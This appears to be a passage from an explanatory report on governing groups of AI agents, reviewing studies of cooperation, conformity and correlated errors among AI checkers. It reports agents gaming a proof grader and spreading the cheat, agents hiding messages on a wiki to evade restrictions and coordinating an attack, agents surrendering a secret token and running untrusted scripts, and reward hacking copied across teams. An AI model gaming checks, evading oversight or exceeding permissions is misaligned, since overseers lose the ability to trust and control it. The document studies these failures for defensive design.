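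Selfish agents can also exploit prosocial ones, so Huang and colleagues want ways to certify that an agent is cooperative. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* reports that recent models consistently act selfishly in one-off dilemmas, and that prosocial instructions or training can help, but only when developers and users choose to use them. *CoopEval* (2026) warns that such methods may not keep working under real incentives and as capabilities grow. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), agents broke contracts when they benefited from doing so, which suggests that agents trading with one another will need real penalties.

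Penalties are a safer starting point than good dispositions for agents that don't know each other, because an agent can read a published penalty but can't reliably inspect a trading partner's motives. Good dispositions are still valuable in cases the penalties don't cover.

Rules can also have very different effects on different models. In *Institutional Red-Teaming*, Chen (2026) kept the agents and their task the same and changed only the rule for who suffers when a group fails. In each game, three agents decided how much of their resources to give towards a shared target. If they fell short, most of the rules eliminated one agent, representing a consequence such as shutdown. If the agents have 1, 5 and 6 units and the target is 10, for example, the two richer agents can meet it by themselves. But if the rule eliminates the poorest agent, they can hold back in the first round and let that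 agent be eliminated.

Chen ran 33,924 games with seven models. Changing only the rule shifted the average share of agents eliminated by 22 to 58 percentage points, depending on the model. No rule was safest for every model. Eliminating the richest agent was the safest rule for Gemini 3 Pro, with 9% of agents eliminated, but the most dangerous for four other models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, with 58% eliminated. A designer would therefore need to test each rule on the models it will govern, and again when those models change.

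Chen also found that publishing a rule can do harm. In single-round games with GPT-5.1, groups lost their poorest agent 81% of the time when the instructions stated that the poorest would be removed. When the same rule applied but the instructions didn't name the victim, this fell to 22%. Over three rounds, the 22% rose to 65% because agents worked out the hidden rule by watching who disappeared. The governance graph partly avoids this danger because it bases penalties on a firm's conduct and not on its wealth. Chen's game was also very simple, and the agents could not talk to one another.

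### The enforcer is itself a central authority

Firms subject to the governance graph's checks have no way to check the enforcer. One Oracle decides what counts as evidence, one Controller imposes every penalty, and the researchers chose the rules after trying several versions. A badly chosen threshold would affect every firm in the market.

The graph limits the enforcer's power. The Controller can't invent a penalty or skip a step, and it refused 244 requests for suspension because the suspicious pattern had not lasted long enough. The log lets outsiders check whether the Controller followed the rules, which they couldn't do with an overseer who decides each case privately. But the log would show no violation if the Controller correctly followed bad rules.

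Published rules may also make evasion easier, which is why Tomašev and colleagues would keep the exact triggers secret. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might learn to stay just inside fixed thresholds, and have not yet tested their system against deliberate attempts to do so. Abdullah X found a mild version of the problem when agents shared computing power under a limit of 30 units each. Among agents that needed less than 30 and were told to maximise everyone's welfare, 2 of 256 asked for exactly 30 when they couldn't see the limit, and 16 of 256 did when they could. A short instruction to ask only for what the task needed reduced the number to zero.

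Agents could write the penalties themselves, which would spread authority more widely, but they may be too lenient. *Internal vs. External* (2026) compared rules that groups of agents wrote for themselves with rules that an outside optimisation program developed. In a game where players contribute to a common fund, the outside program produced a rule that players should spend their own tokens to punish anyone who gave too little. One self-governing group instead set a minimum contribution of 1% of each player's wealth and declared that shortfalls would be corrected automatically, although nothing in the simulation could correct them. The study concludes that such groups are reluctant to write penalties for their own members.

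*Alignment as Institutional Design* (Chai, 2026) compares correcting an AI system's behaviour case by case to running a city with police but no property rights or traffic laws. Chai proposes organising the competing parts of a single AI system so that misbehaviour is "costly, detectable, and correctable". People would still have to make the most basic decisions, including which parts the system has and on what terms they compete, and monitor the results.

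*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) applies Ostrom's distinction between everyday rules and rules about who may make them. Agents can work under everyday rules without a person approving each decision, but someone needs legitimate authority to decide what the system is for and which risks are acceptable. A competition regulator usually gets that authority from a legislature, and courts can overturn its fines. Firms in the governance graph experiment had nobody to appeal to if they were fined.

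## One hundred agents proving theorems: cheating and whistleblowing

Unlike the firms in the governance graph experiment, the agents in a Google DeepMind experiment could complain freely, but nobody enforced the rules. Davide Paglieri and five colleagues described the experiment in *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, published on 3 September 2026. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the researchers set out to see how a large group of agents collaborates, not to test whether they would cheat.

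### The set-up

The researchers gave 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro a list of 71 mathematical statements to prove in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. The list ranged from easy exercises and classical theorems to open questions, such as whether the square of a prime ever divides a Fermat number (a number of the form 2^(2^n) + 1). The technology site tbreak reports that the agents shared core instructions but each had a persona with a mathematical speciality. The researchers presented them as peers at a scientific conference.

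The agents could post on a public board, send private messages and read a shared library. Whenever the automatic grader accepted a proof, the system added it to the library. The agents could also report bugs and grievances through a separate channel. They believed it reached the organisers, but nobody monitored it during the run.

The researchers told every agent that its proofs had to be genuine, and that any attempt to get around the checks would be detected and earn no credit. Only the grader enforced these rules, and according to Kumari (2026) in *Can AI agents police each other?*, it ran a few quick checks and did not fully test whether a proof established what it was supposed to. Each problem locked permanently once the grader accepted a proof, so only the agent that submitted that proof got credit.

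### Thirty-four false proofs in 27 minutes

The run began at 11:18 UTC. By 12:15, the agents had genuinely solved 37 of the 71 problems. Then an agent called prover-theta, stuck on a problem, found a flaw in the grader that let it pass off worthless proofs as real ones. It recorded the trick in its memory as a breakthrough to keep for future runs.

The grader accepted the false proofs, so the system filed them in the library beside the genuine ones. Agents looking there for good techniques worked out how the false proofs had passed, and some copied the method into their own reference files. Others learned it through private messages. Within 27 minutes the grader had marked all 34 remaining problems as solved.

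A monitor that tracked only the pace of work might have missed the cheating, because the rate only about doubled. The agents had been producing a genuine proof about every 92 seconds, and they then produced a false one about every 48 seconds, even though the remaining problems were presumably the hardest.

Paglieri and colleagues sorted the agents into four groups. Exploiters, 9% of the total, ignored the rule and used the flaw. Converts, another 5%, held back at first and then cheated too. Whistleblowers, 24%, refused to cheat and objected. The other 62% never noticed and kept working on real proofs while the list emptied.

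So only 38 agents knew about the flaw, and 14 of them, about 37%, used it. That is more worrying than the 14% in The Next Web's headline, which also counts the 62 agents that never faced the choice. But the agents that noticed the flaw may not be typical of the rest.

Although 86 of the 100 agents never cheated, the group still produced 34 false results. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* calls safety "non-compositional" because a group does not necessarily have the properties of its members. A developer who tested these agents individually and found most of them honest would have learned little about what the library would contain an hour and a half later.

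### Why some agents gave in

The converts obeyed the rule at first, so their reasons for abandoning it matter to anyone designing such a system. One of them, prover-mu, initially feared losing all credit. After seeing other agents' false proofs accepted, it wrote that the warning "now appears to be a bluff".

A threat of certain detection is easy to disprove. Suppose an agent is 90% sure that the organisers catch cheats, and thinks each false proof has a 10% chance of being accepted if they do and a 100% chance if the threat is empty. After the agent sees one false proof accepted, its confidence in the threat should fall to about 47%, and after a second to about 8%. The converts could see a growing library of accepted false proofs. Kumari says they came to treat the automatic checks, rather than their written instructions, as the real rules.

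Competition added to the pressure to cheat, because an honest agent could spend a long time on a proof and then find the problem locked by another agent's fake proof. Prover-nu tried to beat the cheats "with math alone", but changed tactics after losing problems to them. Prover-zeta recorded an "ethical dilemma" and then cheated faster as the list of problems shrank. One convert to cheating wrote, "I need to accelerate my cheating speed now!"

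The organisers had created this race. If they had let several agents earn credit for the same problem, or had waited for an audit before locking it, an honest agent would have lost less by continuing to work honestly. They could also have kept the race and carried out the threat to punish cheating. It is hard to tell which change would have prevented more cheating, because the agents that switched to cheating saw cheats go unpunished and problems get locked at the same time.

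The explanations also rest on what a handful of agents wrote, and an agent's written reasons may not be what led to its choice. Fish and colleagues were able to test this by rewriting their pricing agents' notes, but that kind of test isn't possible in an unplanned episode. In controlled experiments on cheating, researchers can vary one pressure at a time.

### What the whistleblowers tried

Prover-beta lost a difficult problem to another agent, looked in the library to see how that agent had solved it, and found the fake proofs. It messaged three other agents: "I am appalled to inform you that we have been swindled!" It then filed formal reports demanding that the organisers disqualify the cheats, and wrote in its research journal that it would stop proving theorems until they restored the integrity of the contest.

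Prover-rho confirmed the flaw with a private test but declined to exploit it. It filed a report, posted "This conference is a sham" on the public board, and left. Prover-phi demanded that the organisers strip the cheats of credit and reopen the problems. Other agents proposed repairs to the grader, including a separate check that each finished proof matched the statement the agent had been given.

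The cheating and whistleblowing groups overlap. In *Import AI 472*, Clark (2026) quotes the researchers' list of agents that reported the flaw and suggested repairs, which includes prover-zeta and prover-iota, although both had also cheated. An agent can apparently exploit a fault and report it in the same hour, so designers who want to hear about faults might avoid punishing every agent that admits to using one.

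None of this stopped the cheating. The agents could not remove a false proof, block another agent, reopen a problem or impose a penalty. A boycott works when the other side needs the boycotter, as an employer needs its workers, but the cheats needed nothing from prover-beta. When honest agents walked out, the cheats had fewer competitors. Prover-rho's public warning also came too late to save the contest, since by its own account all the problems were already gone.

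Even so, the agents did better here than on Moltbook, where authors hardly ever returned to a thread after someone challenged them. About a quarter of the group noticed misconduct and did something about it without being told to. Information spread among at least some of them, but it never reached anyone with the power to act on it.

People have since built hotlines that agents can use to alert humans to misconduct. РБК-Україна's *"Гаряча лінія" для штучного інтелекту*, a Ukrainian news report, describes two. One, by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is for agents that can open web pages but do little else online. The agent puts its report in the address of the page it requests. The other accepts a one-line message from an agent with full internet access.

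The mathematician Lionel Levine objects that training AI systems to keep watching one another could lead to total automated surveillance. He would rather developers gave them good models of cooperation. A hotline can avoid some of this danger if agents report what they come across in their work and nobody rewards them for the number of reports. But somebody still has to read the reports, and nobody did in the DeepMind run.

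### Ostrom's principles for shared resources

Paglieri and colleagues interpret the episode through Elinor Ostrom's work on commons, resources that many people share, such as a pasture or a fishing ground. The ecologist Garrett Hardin had argued that users will ruin an open commons because, on a shared pasture, each herder gains by adding another animal while everyone bears the damage to the grass. Ostrom found that users often prevent this themselves. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom (2009) cites large studies of irrigation systems in Nepal and forests around the world that challenge the assumption that governments always manage such resources better than their users do.

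Ostrom identified eight design principles that long-lasting arrangements had in common, and Psych Safety's *Beyond Markets and States* summarises them. The DeepMind experiment met few of these principles.

| Principle | What it means for a fishing ground, for example | In the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Everyone knows who may fish and where | Mostly present: there were 100 known agents, though any file that fooled the grader could enter the library |
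| Rules that suit local conditions | Limits follow the local stock, and those who do more of the upkeep get more of the catch | Missing: the first accepted proof took all the credit, however little work went into it |
| A collective say in the rules | The people who fish can help to change the limits | Missing: agents could suggest repairs but not adopt them |
| Monitoring by accountable insiders | Fishers, or guards who answer to them, check the catch | Partly present: every agent could inspect accepted proofs, but nobody had the job of doing so |
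| Graduated sanctions | A first offence brings a small penalty and repeated offences bring larger ones | Missing: the only penalty was loss of credit, and it never reached a proof the grader had passed |
| Cheap, local ways to settle disputes | Two crews can quickly get a ruling on who was there first | Missing: an agent could not formally dispute another's claim |
| Recognition by higher authorities | The government lets the fishers make and enforce their own rules | Missing: the organisers gave the agents no such authority |
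| Several levels of organisation | Village groups belong to a body that manages the whole coast | Missing: the agents formed one group under one grader |

The researchers put most weight on sanctions, dispute settlement and collective choice. tbreak quotes them as calling the outcome "a failure of institutional design, not of normative capacity". The whistleblowers' conduct partly supports this view. Of the agents that knew about the flaw, more refused to exploit it than exploited it, and several could explain exactly what was wrong and how to fix it. But 14 agents knew the rule and broke it anyway, nine of them with little hesitation, so the agents' dispositions also contributed to the failure.

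The comparison with a commons also needs some care, because the experiment had two shared resources, the library of proofs and the list of unsolved problems. Paglieri and colleagues emphasise the library. Reading a proof does not use it up, but false proofs make the library less useful to everyone. The list of problems was more like a fishing ground, since each problem went to whoever took it first. If agents had been able to delete false proofs, they could have cleaned up the library, but they would still have faced the same race for problems.

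Graduated sanctions might have been too slow. In a village that shares water for decades, a small fine for a first offence makes sense. It shows the offender that others have noticed, does not drive away someone who made an honest mistake, and reassures everyone else that they are not the only ones obeying. But the DeepMind agents cleared the list in less than half an hour. If each of the 14 cheats had received only a warning for a first offence, 14 of the 34 false proofs could still have gone through. A better first response would have been to freeze any disputed problem until someone checked the proof, because the organisers could easily reverse a mistaken freeze. Penalties for the agents involved could then have followed in stages.

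Deciding who would hold the new powers is harder. If any agent could delete a proof or suspend another agent, the exploiters could use the same tools against honest competitors. A vote would have depended on the 62 agents that did not know anything was wrong. Human commons face this difficulty too, but their users usually know one another and can see the state of the shared resource for themselves. The whistleblowers seem to have sensed that they needed outside help, because they sent their formal demands to the organisers. Ostrom's last two principles allow for such help, since they place local self-government inside a larger system that recognises it.

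Fixing the grader might have been simpler than giving the agents institutions. Paglieri and colleagues reject this as the main remedy because they expect exploiters to keep finding new flaws, and to be faster and more persistent than those fixing them. Their argument is weaker in formal mathematics than in almost any other field, because a computer can check in great detail what a proof establishes, and the whistleblowers had proposed a stronger check of that kind. It is more convincing for work such as market research or legal advice, where no program can settle how good the work is and people or agents have to argue about it.

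### Whether open channels help

The study's boldest claim is that the channels that spread the cheat also made resistance possible. The whistleblowers' actions support this. Prover-beta could expose the false proofs because everyone could see them in the library, and prover-rho could warn the whole group because there was a public board. Without shared channels, prover-theta might still have cheated, and no other agent would have known.

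Paglieri and colleagues conclude that developers should not simply cut agents off from one another, because the agents will then find back-channels that nobody monitors. They recommend "attractive, structured, auditable, and monitored communication channels" instead (quoted in The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?*). They believe that developers can no longer really choose between a single agent and many. They expect groups of agents to form either by accident or in an environment designed to govern them, much as Tomašev and colleagues expect of agent markets.

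An incident Clark describes fits this prediction. In June 2026, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's had permission to read the web but not to write on it. They used their reading access to leave messages on an obscure German wiki, where researchers later counted 18,000 posts. The agents asked for answers, pooled results and shared methods for getting around their restrictions. Greenblatt's hotline relies on a similar loophole, in that a request to read a page can carry a message out. An operator who closes the loophole to stop agents from conspiring may also stop them from reporting a conspiracy.

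The 2026 Hugging Face incident was more serious. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) recounts how OpenAI agents with no appointed leader coordinated an attack on another company. None of the agents raised an alarm, according to РБК-Україна.

These cases show that agents sometimes build channels when they have none, but not that agents with a good official channel will stop building others. The DeepMind run doesn't show this either, because it had no comparison group working without a library or a message board. Judged only by its outcome, the run looks bad for openness, since the cheat spread fast enough for agents to finish the list and the resistance changed nothing. Many agents also didn't notice any of this, which suggests that a warning everyone can read is of limited use when everyone is busy.

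Ostrom's evidence on communication is more encouraging. In experiments where people share a resource, letting them talk reduces overuse and raises their joint earnings, although standard game theory predicts that talk without enforcement makes no difference. Those people could all gain by agreeing to hold back. In the DeepMind run, however, an agent that refrained from cheating lost the next problem to one that cheated, and much of what the agents shared was how to cheat.

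The speed of a channel may matter as much as its openness. The library published every accepted proof immediately, so agents could learn to cheat from a false proof before anyone had looked at it. A short delay for a second checker would have slowed the spread of cheating and still let every agent inspect the proofs later. Warnings could spread faster than techniques if a proof were visibly marked as disputed after a credible objection. Both changes would keep the channels open, but someone would have to decide which objections are credible, and nobody was reading them during this run.

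### One model, several runs

The times and totals above come from the first run that Paglieri and colleagues document. They found the same split between cheats, converts and whistleblowers in independent repeat runs, so one unusual agent or lucky discovery probably didn't cause it. Repeating the same experiment can't show how the proportions would change with another model, a different task or organisers who answer complaints.

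The agents split even though they were copies of one model, which makes them vulnerable to correlated failure, as the freight company's copies were. Different personas, luck with the problems and memories were apparently enough to put them on opposite sides. This gives some hope that copies can check one another when the fault lies outside them, as it did in this grader. It is much weaker evidence that they can catch a fault in the model itself, which every copy would share.

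The conference setting may also have helped the whistleblowers. Scientists have strong and well-known norms against faking results, and a model that plays a mathematician has read a lot about how mathematicians react to fraud. An agent playing a freight broker might object less to a false invoice. Prover-phi also wrote that somebody had planted the open problems "to test for exploitation and alignment". It was apparently wrong about the experiment's purpose, but an agent may behave better when it suspects it is being tested.

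Other models can behave very differently under pressure from their peers. TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* describes an experiment by AE Studio in which coding agents had to repair a faulty pricing service while guarding a secret token. A forum of 24 other agents had the solution, but to join it an agent had to hand over the token and run an untrusted script. Agents gave up the token in 15% of 181 trials with this forum, compared with 2% on ordinary forums. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol refused in all 50 trials, while DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3 accounted for many of the leaks. A group built on either DeepSeek V4 Flash or GLM-5.3 might produce more converts than Gemini did.

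Of the 43 agents in that experiment that gave up the token to join the forum, only 8 told their users without prompting, but all 43 admitted it when asked directly. The DeepMind organisers waited until the end to read their agents' complaints. An overseer who questions agents during the work, including those that have filed no complaint, might learn of misconduct sooner.

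## Experiments on conformity and the spread of cheating

Questioning more agents helps an overseer only if their answers are at least partly independent. Experimenters have measured two effects that can reduce this independence. Agents may share weaknesses from the start because their makers trained them on similar text by similar methods, and they may influence one another once they can see each other's work.

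### The arithmetic of correlated failure

In Krier's example of a false invoice, the three agents either judged independently or always erred together. Real checkers probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose five of them inspect invoices, each misses 20% of forgeries, and a single objection is enough to stop a payment. If they err independently, the chance that all five miss a forgery is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.00032, or 0.032%.

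Now suppose the five judge as one 30% of the time, perhaps because some forgeries exploit a weakness they all have, and judge independently otherwise. The chance becomes

0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.00032 ≈ 0.06, or about 6%.

Of 10,000 forgeries, about 600 would get through instead of 3. Nearly all of them come from the first term, which doesn't depend on the number of checkers, so adding five more of the same kind would leave the share that gets through at 6%. Halving each checker's error rate would lower it to 3%, and cutting the share of joint judgments from 30% to 10% would lower it to 2%.

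### Models from different makers

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) cast doubt on whether a company can get independent checkers by renting models from several developers. They gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, collected 50 answers to each request from every model, and scored how similar the answers were in meaning. Answers from different models to the same request averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, whereas answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2. Some answers even shared wording, as when DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o were asked to describe a range of phone cases and both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

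Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that comparing with unrelated answers is too easy a test, since any two descriptions of a phone case will have a lot in common. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, they found that between 20% and 32% still scored above 0.8, which Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence. Ordinary pairs passed that level two or three times as often, so some convergence remains. But Jiang and colleagues collected no human answers, and people given the same requests might also repeat one another.

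For checking, shared mistakes matter more than similar prose, because two auditors that write alike may still catch different forgeries. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured shared mistakes directly in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. In one of their datasets, 71 models answered multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, which is the figure Reid and colleagues cite. Choosing among the wrong options at random would have produced a rate of 33%. Models from the same company shared more errors than models from different companies. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when different companies had built them. Better checkers will therefore make fewer mistakes, but other checkers may be less likely to catch those that remain.

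Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much a mixed panel is worth. Nine models from seven makers judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. A formula from survey statistics then converts the panel into an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

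k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges always err together. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. As k grows, the formula approaches 1/φ, so adding similar judges could not raise this above about 2.6.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. Nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. Keeping only the best judge from each maker reduced the panel's value to 1.93 votes. The most closely correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

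Ambiguous sentences explain little of this result. Some of these errors may be defensible readings, because Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed, but the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people gave the same answer. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, but this treats the people as interchangeable, which may make the estimate too high.

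### The naming game

Kohli's judges made correlated errors without seeing one another's answers. Agents that interact can also develop biases that none of them had at the start. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli showed this in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025). They used the naming game, a standard model of how a group settles on an arbitrary convention, such as a word for a new object.

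In the main version, 24 copies of one model played in randomly chosen pairs. Each agent picked a letter from a list of ten without knowing its partner's choice. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five encounters. The instructions did not mention a larger group, so agents had a reason to match their current partner but no reason to seek agreement across the whole group.

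With all four models that Flint Ashery and colleagues tested, every agent in a group eventually used the same letter. Groups of 200 also reached consensus. This fits the theory of appropriateness, in which agents treat what others have done as a precedent.

Some letters won far more often than chance would predict, even when individual agents had no preference. In a version with only Q and M, copies of Llama 3.1 70B chose M 50.8% of the time on their first turn, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. By the third turn they chose it 56.3% of the time. The bias came from how they responded to failure. Agents that had played M and then Q, and failed to match both times, went back to M 85% of the time. Those that had played Q and then M, and also failed both times, went back to Q only 45% of the time. M therefore produced more matches, which made agents more likely to keep using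 it. Asking each agent for its favourite letter would not have revealed this bias.

Group size also affects which option agents settle on. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, ran the game with pairs of words that carry social meaning. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more settled on "gay". For "her" and "his", single agents from four makers had nearly identical preferences, yet groups of Qwen and Phi agents chose "her" while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents chose "his". Flint and colleagues point out that this mismatch is between a group and its own members, which is different from a conflict with human values.

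An established convention can also be easy to overturn. Flint Ashery and colleagues let groups of agents settle on one letter, then added agents that always played the other. Depending on the model and the letter, the added agents had to make up from 2% to 67% of the group before everyone switched. In the 2% case, one agent in a group of about 48 was enough, whereas groups of people need about 25%.

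### The majority force

Agents in the naming game earned points for matching, but those in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) had no incentive to agree. Half of them started with one of two meaningless options and half with the other. The software picked one agent at a time, showed it everyone else's current choice and asked it to choose again. The agents had no memory, and nothing in their instructions favoured the majority.

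For nearly every model, one formula described how the agents chose. Let m be the number of agents supporting option A minus the number supporting B, divided by the total. If 50 agents split 30 to 20, m is 0.2. The probability that the next agent chooses A is

P(A) = ½ × [tanh(β × m) + 1],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. De Marzo and colleagues call β the majority force. If β is 0, the agent in effect tosses a coin. With a 30 to 20 split, it picks the more popular option about 60% of the time if β is 1 and about 77% of the time if β is 3. Physicists use the same formula for a magnet, in which each atom tends to line up with the rest.

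The formula also predicts whether a group will reach consensus. If β is below 1, no lasting majority forms. For a group to reach full agreement quickly, β must exceed about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, β also falls as the group grows, so beyond a certain size consensus would take impractically long.

| Model | Group size at which consensus breaks down |
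|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo | Already failed to agree in groups of 50 |
| Llama 3 70B | About 30 |
| GPT-4o | About 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | About 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Above 1,000, the largest group tested |

More capable models were generally able to agree in larger groups. These models are all old, and if the trend has continued, current ones may conform in groups of many thousands. That could help them divide a large project, but De Marzo told ScienceAlert that the results show only a basic ingredient of cooperation. When agents program together, the same tendency could lead them to keep choosing an inefficient method because it is already common in the code.

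Agents with a weak majority force choose almost at random, so they are no more useful as checkers than agents that always follow the crowd. A group's failure to agree therefore doesn't show that its members think independently.

Meaningless options leave open whether agents would also abandon a view they already favour. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, gave nine models 100 pairs of opposing opinions and added the model's own leaning, h, to the formula:

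P(A) = ½ × {tanh[β × (m + h)] + 1}

A strong leaning prevails even when most agents start with the opposite view. Copies of Google's Gemma 3 27B returned to favouring renewable energy over fossil fuels even when nearly all of them had started out favouring fossil fuels. Their leaning towards "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification" was weaker. Groups that started evenly divided settled on the first, but when 45 of 50 agents started with the second, almost every group stayed with it.

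A temporary push can have the same effect. The experimenters took a group of 50 agents, added 35 that never changed their opinion, and removed those 35 once the group had switched. The group kept its new opinion, even though the agents had no memory. In some cases, fewer than one unchanging agent for every ten regular ones was enough. For more than 60% of the opinion pairs, a group of Gemma 3 27B agents could get stuck on the opinion it would not have chosen from an even start.

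This is another way a group of individually safe agents can be unsafe. Testing each agent alone would miss it, because each one still gives its usual answer when it can't see anyone else's opinion.

### How one cheat leads to others

An agent harms nobody by choosing the same letter as others, and it breaks no rule by following the crowd when asked only for an opinion. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether agents also copy behaviour that their instructions forbid. This is unclear from real incidents. The Cooperative AI Foundation notes that agents which shared cheats on a message board probably found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid avoided this problem by planting the cheats. The study consists of 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, and Vaid recorded the design and predictions of each experiment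 before running it.

The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. Their instructions prohibited writing code to fit particular tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not finish the task. An honest agent could submit a correct program and fail the test, or report that the test was faulty. An agent cheated by writing a program that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

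Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. 7% of its agents cheated when working alone. In teams whose members could read one another's earlier submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, before there were any submissions to read. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence in the team instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When agents working alone received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.

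Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in the record, 94% went on to cheat too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Part of that gap may come from the problems themselves, since teammates will probably tend to cheat on the same problems. Experiments with planted cheats are better evidence of the record's effect, because they compare agents working on the same problems.

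| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The 94% figure therefore applies only to one model and to tasks where an honest agent cannot pass. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials.

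Rejecting a cheat often failed to stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, 96% of agents copied a cheat that the record marked as accepted. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the offender, 68% still copied it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then read the record still cheated.

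An accepted cheat seems both to suggest that the system permits cheating, which explains why the label matters, and to show a working way past a test that no honest program can pass. Rejecting the cheat removes the suggestion of permission but leaves the method in the record, where everyone can read it.

Cheating also carried over to new work. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. This supports Drexler's preference for starting each job without memories of the last.

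Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far cheating would spread from a single agent. Every agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, with no labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 others always submitted honest work. Where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

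### Mixing models

Using several different models protects better against rule-breaking than against honest mistakes. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 behaved very differently from the OpenAI models, so a team that included it would probably have produced at least one report of the faulty test. The models on Kohli's panel also came from different companies, but they misread the same sentences. Kohli calculates that halving the correlation between the nine judges would make them worth 3.5 independent votes instead of 2.2.

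A company can't simply pick the most honest developer, either. Vaid notes that *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite ranking, with Claude Opus 4.7 copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. The study also found that agents built on small open models could lead stronger commercial models to cheat. The safety of a mixed team may therefore be limited by how well its members resist the worst of them. The naming-game studies used groups of identical models, so they can't show whether a mixed group would be harder to tip.

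Weighting the votes can offset some of the remaining correlation between judges. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) gives less weight to models that tend to fail together, and its method beat a simple majority in a test with three judges. The gain is limited because reweighting cannot supply an opinion that no judge holds. The more reliable of the methods Kohli tried closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. Adding a person with access to the bank records may help more than adding a tenth language model.

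### Separating information

The majority force depends on agents seeing a list of other agents' choices, so checkers that must record their verdicts before seeing anyone else's have no majority to follow. This restriction does little harm in a final inspection but more while the work is going on, since the teams that Mao and colleagues studied became faster and more accurate by sharing their findings.

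Checkers that reach their verdicts separately can still share weaknesses, as the nine judges show, so they also need different evidence. In the invoice example, one could examine the document, another the delivery record and a third the supplier's bank account. A forger would then have to make all three sets of records look right, even if the checkers were copies of one model.

Where agents must share their work, designers can control what enters the record and when. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents can't see. Deleting rejected cheats from the record might also help, since agents copy the method even when it is labeled as unacceptable. Nobody tested this in these experiments.

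### Protecting dissent

The figure of 0.032% applies only if one objection can stop a payment. If the five checkers decide by majority vote, a forgery gets through whenever three or more of them miss it. That happens 5.8% of the time even if they err independently, and about 10% of the time if they act as a single checker in 30% of cases. Ignoring minority objections can therefore let through as many forgeries as correlated errors do.

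In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voted on legal questions. The majority was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but it is hard to know which one to believe, so an objection is most useful when it leads someone to look at the evidence again.

If a single objection can stop the process, and each of five independent checkers wrongly objects to 5% of genuine invoices, about 23% of genuine invoices will need a second look. That much rechecking may be reasonable for large payments but excessive for small ones.

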